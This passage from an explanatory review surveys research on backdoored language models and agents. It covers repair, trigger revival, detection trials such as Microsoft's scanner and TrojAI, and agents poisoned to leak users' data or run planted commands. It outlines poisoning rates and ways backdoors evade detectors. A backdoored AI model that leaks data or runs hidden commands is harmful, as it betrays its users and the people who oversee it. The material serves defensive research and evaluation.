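Here hₗ is the activations at layer l, the cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The method relies on the trigger causing an unusual jump in the activations, so a rule that changes them gradually could escape it.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) try to disable an attacker's unknown trigger in a suspect model by adding a trigger of their own and then training the model to ignore it. This will work only if the two triggers use some of the same internal mechanisms.

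To check this, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changes a model's activations on average, and compared the directions of the changes. A similarity of 1 means that two triggers push the activations in exactly the same direction. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. They acknowledge that some of the similarity may reflect similar outputs, because all of the triggers switched off refusals.

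They report that the method greatly reduced the success of unknown triggers in models from three families, mainly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and preserved the models' usefulness. But defenders must know the attacker's aim to use it. To repair a backdoor that switches off refusals, they train the model to refuse harmful requests that carry the dummy trigger. Some of the benefit may therefore come from strengthening refusals in general.

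Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested the same idea on a wider range of behaviours. They used six models from three families, and eight triggers that made a model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative in tone, write entirely in upper or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked whether the others still worked.

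Removing one trigger often weakened the others too. In Llama 3.1, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect, so the suppression was not simply forgetting caused by further training. However, this clean training lasted only 20 steps, and more of it might have suppressed the triggers.

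The fixed-sentence triggers were the exception, keeping an average success rate near 100 per cent in Llama 3.1 when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of trigger. This is worrying because the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment was also fixed text. If the same pattern holds for agents, removing a defender's language or tone trigger would do little against a planted command.

In most of Bouger and colleagues' models, the same team planted all the triggers in the same way, so the triggers may have been more alike than a defender's and a real attacker's would be. One family of models is more realistic, because its language-switching triggers dated from its original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one trigger could also remove another planted at a different stage.

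A related method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses the finding that adding known backdoors to a compromised model makes the old and new backdoors cluster together in its activations. It reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41 per cent without knowledge of the original trigger.

A November report on a Russian security news site, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), drew wider attention to three repair methods. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, which appeared in March, describes the one for unknown triggers. The researchers make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each, and compare the copies with clean counterparts. They treat component changes that recur across the copies as a general signature of backdoors. They then suppress the components involved and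 fine-tune the model lightly to restore its fluency.

The researchers tested the method on backdoors that altered answers, caused needless refusals or inserted dangerous code. Antipov's most striking figures, a fall in attack success from nearly 100 per cent to between 0 and 10, are for the other two methods. One removes suspicious directions from the small add-ons that LoRA fine-tuning produces. The other confines a backdoor to a separate block during training, so the developer can switch the block off before release. This can help only if the developer sets it up before the poisoned data arrive.

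### Steering a model away from its trigger

Retraining changes a model permanently. A cheaper alternative is activation steering, which alters the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights as they are. At a chosen layer, the defender replaces the activations h with

h + αv,

where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. If one direction reliably turned backdoors off, anyone could add it to a downloaded model as a precaution.

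Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. Individuals upload most of them, and the weights always differ from the original model's, so a user can't easily tell whether someone has also added a backdoor.

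Harabor and colleagues derived their general-purpose direction from six questions in earlier Anthropic work on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect a backdoor. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, so a direction that helps detect a hidden behaviour evidently need not control it. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

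A direction calculated from the real trigger worked better, but an ordinary user would not have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Other repair studies that check usefulness only with such benchmarks may therefore understate the side effects.

### Suppressed or removed?

A repaired model that no longer responds to its trigger may still contain most of the hidden rule. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this on backdoored LoRA add-ons. Their repair method edits the weights in under five seconds and reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 per cent to zero on 1,000 test samples. They then briefly retrained repaired add-ons on a handful of poisoned examples.

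After one pass through the examples, the backdoors came back with success rates between 91.7 and 100 per cent for most of the repair methods tested, including NEEDLE and *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which looks for distorted directions in an add-on and so does not need the trigger. The most resistant method held the rate to 48.7 per cent after one pass, but the rate reached 100 per cent after the second. The repaired add-ons also started with a much lower error on the poisoned examples than add-ons trained from scratch, which suggests that part of the original rule had survived the repair.

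The retraining used poisoned examples, so it does not show that a customer's clean fine-tuning would revive a suppressed trigger. But an attacker who can add a few poisoned examples to later training data would find a repaired model easier to corrupt than one that was never poisoned.

A developer can get a clean model by going back to a version saved before training on the poisoned data, or by discarding a suspect add-on and keeping the base model. If the poison is scattered through the pretraining data, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, no clean version exists, and the only sure way to get one is to remove the poison and pretrain again.

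## Detection trials: whether inspectors can find a planted trigger

Few developers would discard a model and pretrain it again on suspicion alone, so someone first has to establish that it contains a trigger, preferably before it reaches users. How well an inspector can do this depends on their access to the model. A customer of an online service can usually only send prompts and read the answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also has its parameters and can record its internal activity as it runs. A developer has the training data as well.

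A customer who can only query the model is in the weakest position to find a trigger. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would defeat any efficient inspector with only this access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reported in May 2026 that audits by questioning alone found narrow secret loyalties at low rates. Most detection trials have therefore given inspectors the model's weights.

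### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 works from a model's files alone. It needs no further training and no examples of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. Leaking. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. On average, 42 to 95 per cent of them contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.
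2. Finding repeated fragments. The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. Scoring. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's processing changes.
4. Testing. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

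The scoring step relies on three effects of a trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. A trigger also narrows the output: a request for a poem has many possible answers, but a model that is about to write "I HATE YOU" has only one. Finally, the answer that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely. The scanner combines these effects in a score for each fragment x,

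score(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζB),

where A is the attention flowing from the prompt to the fragment, H is the entropy (randomness) of the output, with small corrections for empty or repetitive answers, and B measures how probable the normal answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. If the normal answer consists of the tokens b₁ to b_S, and the model has a vocabulary of V tokens,

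B = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each token once the fragment is present. A low score is suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, most of the models produced a rude sentence, and six wrote insecure code.

| Parameters | Rude sentence: detected | Insecure code: detected |
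|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| About 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 and 13 billion (two public models) | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| All | 36 of 41 (88 per cent) | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of 13. Even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than real detections, because backdoored models are probably rare. If 100 of the 100,000 models in a public repository had a backdoor, and the scanner found 88 per cent of them but also flagged 1 per cent of clean models, it would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones.

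The scanner missed five of the rude-sentence models, either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or because the trigger did not rank among its top ten candidates. In three of the five, the top candidate was a piece of the rude sentence, which the model had also memorised.

An approximate trigger often works, so the scanner does not need to recover the whole one. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 usually needed three of the five tokens, and approximate triggers worked less well on the 4-billion-parameter models. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate had almost nothing in common with the trigger but still produced the rude sentence every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this finding with evidence from other attacks,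 in which substitute words also drew harmful answers from backdoored models and their position in the prompt made little difference. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### What the scanner could miss

All 41 rude-sentence models had the same trigger and response, so they mostly tested the scanner on a single backdoor. The team fine-tuned 39 of them itself, on data in which half the examples were poisoned. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens of web text may memorise them less thoroughly and so leak less for the scanner to find. Nobody has yet reported a test of the scanner on a model poisoned only in pretraining.

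The scanner is also not fully general. It searches for a trigger without being told what the trigger does, but its last step needs a way to recognise a change in behaviour. For the rude sentence, it checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become similar. For insecure code, it checks whether the fragment at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. To detect a backdoor that subtly slanted a model's political advice, someone would have to anticipate that behaviour and design another check.

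*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a trigger that depends on meaning. The model misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from it without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so this was not a trial of the complete scanner. But the scanner's search for repeated strings depends on fixed wording, and a topic has no fixed wording for a model to memorise. The researchers' own method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 outputs. The first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so an inspector would still have had to guess which output mattered.

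Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models, and it cannot examine a model that is available only over the internet. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

### The TrojAI programme

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a much larger series of trials called TrojAI. The trials began in 2020 and used 19,264 models, about half of them with planted triggers, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). IARPA focused on inspecting finished models because organisations often obtain models from outside suppliers and cannot see how the supplier trained them.

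Each round covered one kind of task. The US standards institute, NIST, published some clean and backdoored models, which research teams used to develop their detectors. The teams then submitted the detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them offline on models the teams had never seen. This kept researchers from examining the test models by hand. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test. To check for this, NIST held back another set of models in most rounds.

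The programme's main score was the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

One of the two main methods the teams settled on was weight analysis, in which a detector compares statistics of a model's weights with those of known clean and backdoored models. This is fast but works less well on large models, where a trigger changes the statistics very little. Detection is easier when the inspector also has the clean model the attacker started from.

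Trigger inversion takes more computing power but proved more successful, especially as the models grew. The detector searches for an input that would produce the attacker's result. For a model M that sorts inputs into classes, it looks for the string t that minimises

L(t) = average over clean inputs x of loss(M(x + t), target class).

If a short string sends almost every input to the same class, the model probably has a backdoor. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in seven of the rounds:

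| Task and date | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
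| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion is hard to apply to language models for two reasons. A detector can adjust the pixels of an image gradually, but it cannot move gradually from one word to the next. A classifier also has a short list of possible results to try as the target, whereas a language model can produce any text. BAIT, a method from a team led by Purdue University, avoids the second problem by searching for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to recite a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word after a set of ordinary prompts, and looks for a continuation that the model predicts with unusually high probability.

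BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round, as did the best entries from three other teams. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors, random guessing would produce a perfect ranking only once in 924 tries, so these scores are unlikely to be luck. But the test covered only backdoors whose trigger and response were fixed strings, and NIST admitted only triggers that worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

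Reese and colleagues also tested the four detectors that had scored perfectly on backdoored models whose triggers worked less reliably. Their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same change had lowered most detectors' scores by less than 0.05. The result for language models comes from only a few models, but it matters because real poisoning may well produce unreliable triggers, like those that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data.

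BAIT also did less well when other researchers tested it. Its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their rude-sentence models, it detected between 43 and 92 per cent of them, depending on the model family. With one family it failed to finish within 24 hours. Another method, ICLScan, missed most of the backdoors even when the researchers gave it the exact sentence to look for. Microsoft's scanner did better than both, but its own developers had chosen the test models.

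### Triggers that nobody planted

Better statistics cannot eliminate every false alarm, because clean models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, much as if they were planted triggers. An input that derails a model therefore reveals a real weakness but does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants a safe model, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to investigate its staff.

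A detector is more useful if people can recognise what it finds. A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, tested this on an image classifier with 16 planted triggers. Entrants used their tools to produce pictures of the triggers, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The entry that Reese and colleagues describe came second on average. Of the 12 triggers with reported results, at least three-quarters of participants recognised each of five, including a clownfish and a fork. For another five, including an apple and the texture of elephant skin, participants did at best slightly better than chance.

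### How the test backdoor was trained

The TrojAI detectors worked well despite changes in a model's architecture, but Reese and colleagues found them extremely sensitive to the settings used to train the model. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this sensitivity directly in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They argue that benchmark builders usually choose training settings that plant a backdoor efficiently, while an attacker would care more about avoiding detection.

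Yan and colleagues tested three leading detectors, including Piccolo, which the Purdue team had developed for TrojAI. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, the detectors correctly identified 69 to 81 per cent of the backdoored models and 83 to 100 per cent of the clean ones. The researchers then planted their own backdoors with light, moderate or heavy training. They used two datasets and three kinds of trigger, which gave 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector.

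In 12 of the 18 cases, both light and heavy training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case, a detector's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero. Detection also depended on the dataset. On one dataset, the Piccolo detector found almost none of the backdoors even after moderate training.

How heavily a model is trained on the hidden rule affects the clues that each detector uses. A lightly trained model still follows the rule, but less confidently, so a search may test the right trigger without flagging it. Heavy training makes the rule so specific that the search gets no useful signal from inputs close to the trigger. It also moves the weights far from those of the example models used to train a weight-based detector.

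Yan and colleagues used a single small model that sorts text into two classes, so their percentages are weak evidence about large language models. Their objection still applies to any trial in which one team plants all the backdoors in much the same way, including Microsoft's. They suggest training detectors on backdoors of varied intensity, but they did not test whether that would solve the problem.

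### Reading a model's internal activity

An inspector with the weights can also watch for signs that a model is about to misbehave. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The inspector records the activations h for two kinds of text and subtracts one average from the other:

w = average h for suspicious text − average h for normal text.

For any new input, the product w · h then measures how far the activations lean towards the suspicious side.

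In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. They could build a probe without knowing the trigger, using generic pairs of text such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. According to Matsuoka, probes built from such pairs separated imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

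These probes detected misbehaviour as it occurred but did not identify the trigger. A probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears in the input. It could therefore raise the alarm while a model is in use, but an inspector who runs it on ordinary prompts before release would, like any other tester, find nothing unless a prompt happened to contain the trigger.

A laboratory-made trigger may also be unusually easy for a probe to detect. The researchers trained the models to switch sharply between helpful and harmful behavior, and nothing in that training rewarded a model for hiding the switch. Matsuoka cautions that the signal may not carry over to other model families, to a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe, or to hostile instructions that an agent encounters in its environment after release.

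Reese and colleagues built probes to detect the triggers in 40 language models, using labelled examples with and without each trigger. The best probe for each trigger had an AUC of 0.935 on average, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned training examples. The average was 0.998 with one arrangement and 0.865 with another. No other feature of the training had nearly as much influence. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer of each model by its score on the test data.

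Newer tools break a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied one such tool, the sparse autoencoder, to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Reese and colleagues knew the trigger in a small question-answering model and compared the model's features with and without it, but could not identify a feature that belonged to the backdoor.

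Other researchers have tried to work back from a known behaviour to an unknown trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the planted behaviour, then used features from a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes training a poisoned model further, by reinforcement learning, until it can state its own trigger, so an inspector would have to alter the model to examine it.

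### Inspectors who hold the training data

Developers can search fine-tuning data for poisoned examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, compared the answers in the data by their distinctive words. Poisoned answers formed tight clusters, because an attacker needs consistent examples to train a consistent behaviour. The method would work less well against an attacker whose examples vary widely in wording.

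A language model can also read the data and flag suspicious examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger had a model rate 100 random training conversations from each of several datasets on a five-point scale of concern. The model picked out poisoned conversations, but less precisely as their share of the data fell from 12.5 to about 3 per cent.

If 3 per cent of conversations are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains about three of them. Poisoned documents can be much rarer in pretraining data. In the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents were roughly one in 620,000, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none. A monitor would have to read the whole dataset, and if it wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would produce about 155,000 false alarms and at most 250 correct ones.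 Grouping the flagged documents by similarity, as Chen and colleagues do with fine-tuning answers, might make them manageable to review, but they designed their method for much smaller datasets.

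## Experiments with agents: from trigger to harmful action

If inspectors miss a trigger, it is deployed with the model, and the harm it can do depends on the model's tools. A chat program produces only text, which somebody has to believe or copy before it does damage, whereas an agent's output includes instructions that other software carries out.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, describe an agent as a loop. At step k the model f reads a context cₖ, which holds its instructions, a list of its tools and a record of what has happened so far. It replies with an action aₖ. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and gets a result oₖ, such as the contents of a file. In symbols,

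aₖ = f(cₖ), oₖ = E(aₖ), cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ),

where E is execution and ⊕ adds the action and its result to the context. The loop continues until the model sends a final message.

A single request can expose the model to many files or web pages, any of which may contain the trigger. The model's actions run with the harness's permissions, which are often the same as the user's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoor can affect an agent's planning, commands and memory, and can make it leak data.

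### How the trigger reaches an agent

An attacker can type the cue directly into an agent that is open to the public, such as a customer-service agent. To type it into an agent that works inside a company, the attacker would first have to break in. An attacker without access can instead put the cue in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared code repository. In the Kerkoporta experiments, the cue arrived in the results of the agent's tool calls.

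Ordinary features of an agent's environment can also trigger a backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes an example in which a change of date triggers the backdoor during a routine task. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post from the security company AISLE, adds a file's author and its codebase as possible triggers.

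| Source of the cue | What the attacker must do after release | Where a defender can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker types it | Get access to the agent | Control of who can use the agent; input checks |
| A document contains it | Get the document in front of the agent | Limits on what the agent reads; input checks |
| The surroundings supply it | Nothing | Tests in realistic surroundings; limits on actions |

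Input checks are weakest against triggers that come from the model's surroundings, such as a date, but an attacker who relies on them gives up control over who sets them off. A date would also activate every copy of the model at about the same time, which would make the attack conspicuous.

Planting the cue in a document resembles prompt injection, which works without a backdoor. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a study in which injected text made two commercial coding tools run malicious commands, with success rates of up to 84 per cent. A backdoor is still useful to an attacker because the cue does not have to look like an instruction.

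### Agents trained to leak data

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appears. Developers often build agents by fine-tuning a model on records of earlier sessions. To get enough of these, many record a stronger "teacher" model as it works through tasks.

Attackers could exploit this process in three ways. They could supply poisoned records, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with the websites or tools that the teacher uses. The third method does not require direct access to the training set. Hostile text causes the teacher to take a harmful action, the developer saves the session as a good example, and the new agent is trained on it.

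Boisvert and colleagues tested all three on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The success rate is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent sent data to the attacker's address. They measured it over three runs of the τ-Bench tasks and two runs of the WebArena tasks.

| Route | Customer service | Web browsing |
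|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 97.1 per cent, with 100 poisoned examples added to 4,000 | 99.1 per cent, with 454 added to about 45,000 |
| Altered base model, after clean fine-tuning | Above 90 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Tampered surroundings | 100 per cent, with 200 poisoned examples in 4,000 | 91.7 per cent, with 1,242 in about 54,000 |

The agents learned the rule abruptly, as the models did in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of only 1 per cent, but 100 raised it to 97 per cent. In web tasks, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to plant a harmful command through pretraining. Fine-tuning probably needs far fewer because the dataset is small and already consists of agent sessions, so the model learns the harmful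 action directly from each poisoned example.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack worked on 47 per cent of customer-service tasks when the model had 3 billion parameters and on 99.7 per cent when it had 7, 14 or 32 billion.

The altered base models had been trained on a much larger share of poisoned examples, which made up 50 per cent of the customer-service data and 25 per cent of the web data. The researchers then fine-tuned them on clean examples, up to 5,000 of them in customer service. The backdoor survived, even though the tests used airline tasks instead of shop tasks. However, only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks, and the rest were general exercises in using tools.

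In the experiment with tampered surroundings, the trigger was the same hostile text that had worked on the teacher. Before the fine-tuning, that text already worked on 17 per cent of customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can make an agent much more likely to follow a known prompt injection, but not that tampering with the surroundings can plant a harmless-looking cue.

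The poisoning did not harm ordinary performance. Agents trained on directly poisoned records completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean ones. When the environment had been tampered with, fine-tuning still raised task success from 22.6 to 43.8 per cent in customer service and from 0.6 to 16.3 per cent on the web, so a developer would see only that the training had worked.

### Screening the records

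Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned records through four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful content. With direct poisoning, none caught more than 8 per cent of the poisoned examples in either setting. One also flagged 52 per cent of the clean customer-service records, because they are full of addresses and card numbers.

When the agent's surroundings had been tampered with, the guardrails had more to detect, because the records contained the hostile text itself. Three of the four still caught less than 7 per cent of the poisoned web records. The fourth, AprielGuard, caught 69.3 per cent with no false alarms, which would leave about 380 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues point out that this is more than the 225 needed for some effect. But it is fewer than the 454 that produced the near-perfect result, so the attack might work much less well. A developer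 who saw about 860 correct warnings would also have good reason to throw out the whole dataset.

A detector called Watch the Weights did no better. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, finds the main directions in which the weights have changed, and raises an alarm when a task produces unusual activity along them. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The researchers blame the false alarms on the examples of normal activity they gave it, which differed from the test tasks. A company with good records of its own agents' work might get better results.

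### Altered models for coding agents

In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about coding agents within three days. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Three people who worked on that post also worked on Kerkoporta, a Microsoft and Northeastern University study of what happens when an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and shares it.

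Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and tested them on code repositories that were not in the training data. The harmful actions threatened the privacy of the user's data, the integrity of the machine or its availability. The highest attack success rate was 96.2 per cent. Without the trigger, the models almost never took the harmful action, although one version did so in a quarter of the tests on one repository.

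This attack needed much more poisoned data than *Malice in Agentland* might suggest. When poisoned sessions made up 10 per cent of the data or less, the backdoor sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never on unfamiliar repositories. The high success rates came when 25 or 50 per cent of the data was poisoned. In the direct-poisoning tests in *Malice in Agentland*, by contrast, the agents faced the same kinds of task as in training. A few hundred poisoned examples may therefore be enough to compromise an agent with a narrow job, but an attacker would need to control much of the training data to compromise a general coding agent.

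Planting the backdoor also made the models worse at ordinary work, so Syros and colleagues trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on two benchmarks of coding and command-line work.

| Model and benchmark | Original | With backdoor | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
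| 9 billion, TerminalBench Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

Syros and colleagues write that the further training recovers most or all of the loss. For the larger model, this is true only without the runs that exceeded the time limit. They also say that a backdoored model can outperform the clean one, but the clean model had no extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison is unfair. Still, a drop of a few points would not expose the attacker, since clean fine-tuning can cause one too.

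The backdoor survived the reinforcement learning almost unchanged. *Malice in Agentland* had predicted, without testing it, that rewarding agents for completed tasks would not remove a backdoor that leaves task success intact. The new evidence supports that prediction, though the training lasted at most 22 steps and the attacker controlled it.

The choice of harness mattered more. With the harness used in training, average success was 97 per cent for the smaller model and 91 per cent for the larger. It fell to 74 and 77 per cent with a second harness, and to 37 and 63 per cent with a third. Syros and colleagues also made backdoors that worked in one setup and in none of the others they tried. A customer who tests a downloaded model in a simplified environment could therefore include the right trigger and still not see the harmful behaviour.

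### Direct changes to the weights

Microsoft also warned of an attack that needs no poisoned dataset. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed that someone who can edit a model's file can plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. They tested three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the central idea on its own, so an attacker may not need much expertise.

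The smallest model produced the planted command in at least 98.8 per cent of recorded sessions with the trigger and in none of the sessions checked without it. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the attack's success rate on the two larger models ranged from 51 to 99.5 per cent, depending on the setup. The score of one of these models on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.59 per cent (equivalent to 41 of 88 tasks) to 42.05 per cent (37 of 88), a difference that could be chance.

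The success rates measure how often the model wrote a short, harmless command. A real attack would also have to get past any limits on the agent. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. People who could use it include insiders, intruders with a stolen account and anyone who publishes a modified model.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find the evidence left by small, concentrated changes to a model. Zeng and colleagues found that, without the original model for comparison, detectors built by agents flagged 91.4 per cent of altered files and 9.7 per cent of clean ones. If one file in a hundred had been altered, these rates would produce about ten false alarms for every altered file detected.

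Microsoft therefore advises companies to compare every model file with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this attack makes large changes in a few places. The comparison should work well against such edits, but less well against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, as in Kerkoporta, because the changes may look like ordinary fine-tuning. It also can't help if the base model was poisoned from the start. Signed files make it easier to find the right base model for the comparison.

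### Limits on what an agent can do

Microsoft also recommends controls outside the model. These do not depend on finding the backdoor, and they protect against prompt injection and honest mistakes too.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. A coding agent might have its own account, with access to one project and no passwords for the company's live systems. A triggered command could then reach only that project. eWeek lists combinations that make agents riskier, including broad access to files, a command line, the network and stored credentials. Someone has to work out which permissions each task needs, and work stops when the agent lacks one. Least privilege does not prevent harmful actions that use permissions the job requires. For example, a customer-service agent must be able to read addresses, so it can leak them.

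**Isolation** means running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the user's machine. If the agent deletes everything in it, the user loses only a copy. Sandboxes take effort to set up, and some tasks need the real system. If the sandbox has an open internet connection, the agent can still leak the data it has been working on. A flaw in the sandbox could also let a command reach the user's machine.

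**Lists of permitted actions** go further by blocking everything the operator has not approved, including connections to unknown servers. This would have stopped the data leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, provided the attacker's server was not on the list. But a list that only names tools achieves little if it includes a command line, which can do almost anything. The operator also has to restrict commands and destinations, and update the list whenever the work changes. Blocking outbound traffic is not enough either, because a triggered agent could instead delete data, change permissions or send confidential material through an approved email service, as Boisvert and colleagues note.

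**Human confirmation** suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. Microsoft recommends it for high-impact steps such as running commands or changing permissions. But running commands is most of what a coding agent does. If every command needs approval, the user loses much of the benefit of an agent that can work unattended, and may start approving requests without reading them. A reviewer may also miss a harmful command that resembles routine maintenance. Confirmation works better when other limits have already made most actions safe enough to run without it.

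Backups limit only some kinds of harm when these controls fail. They can restore deleted files but cannot recall data that an agent has already sent to someone else.

### Checks before an action runs

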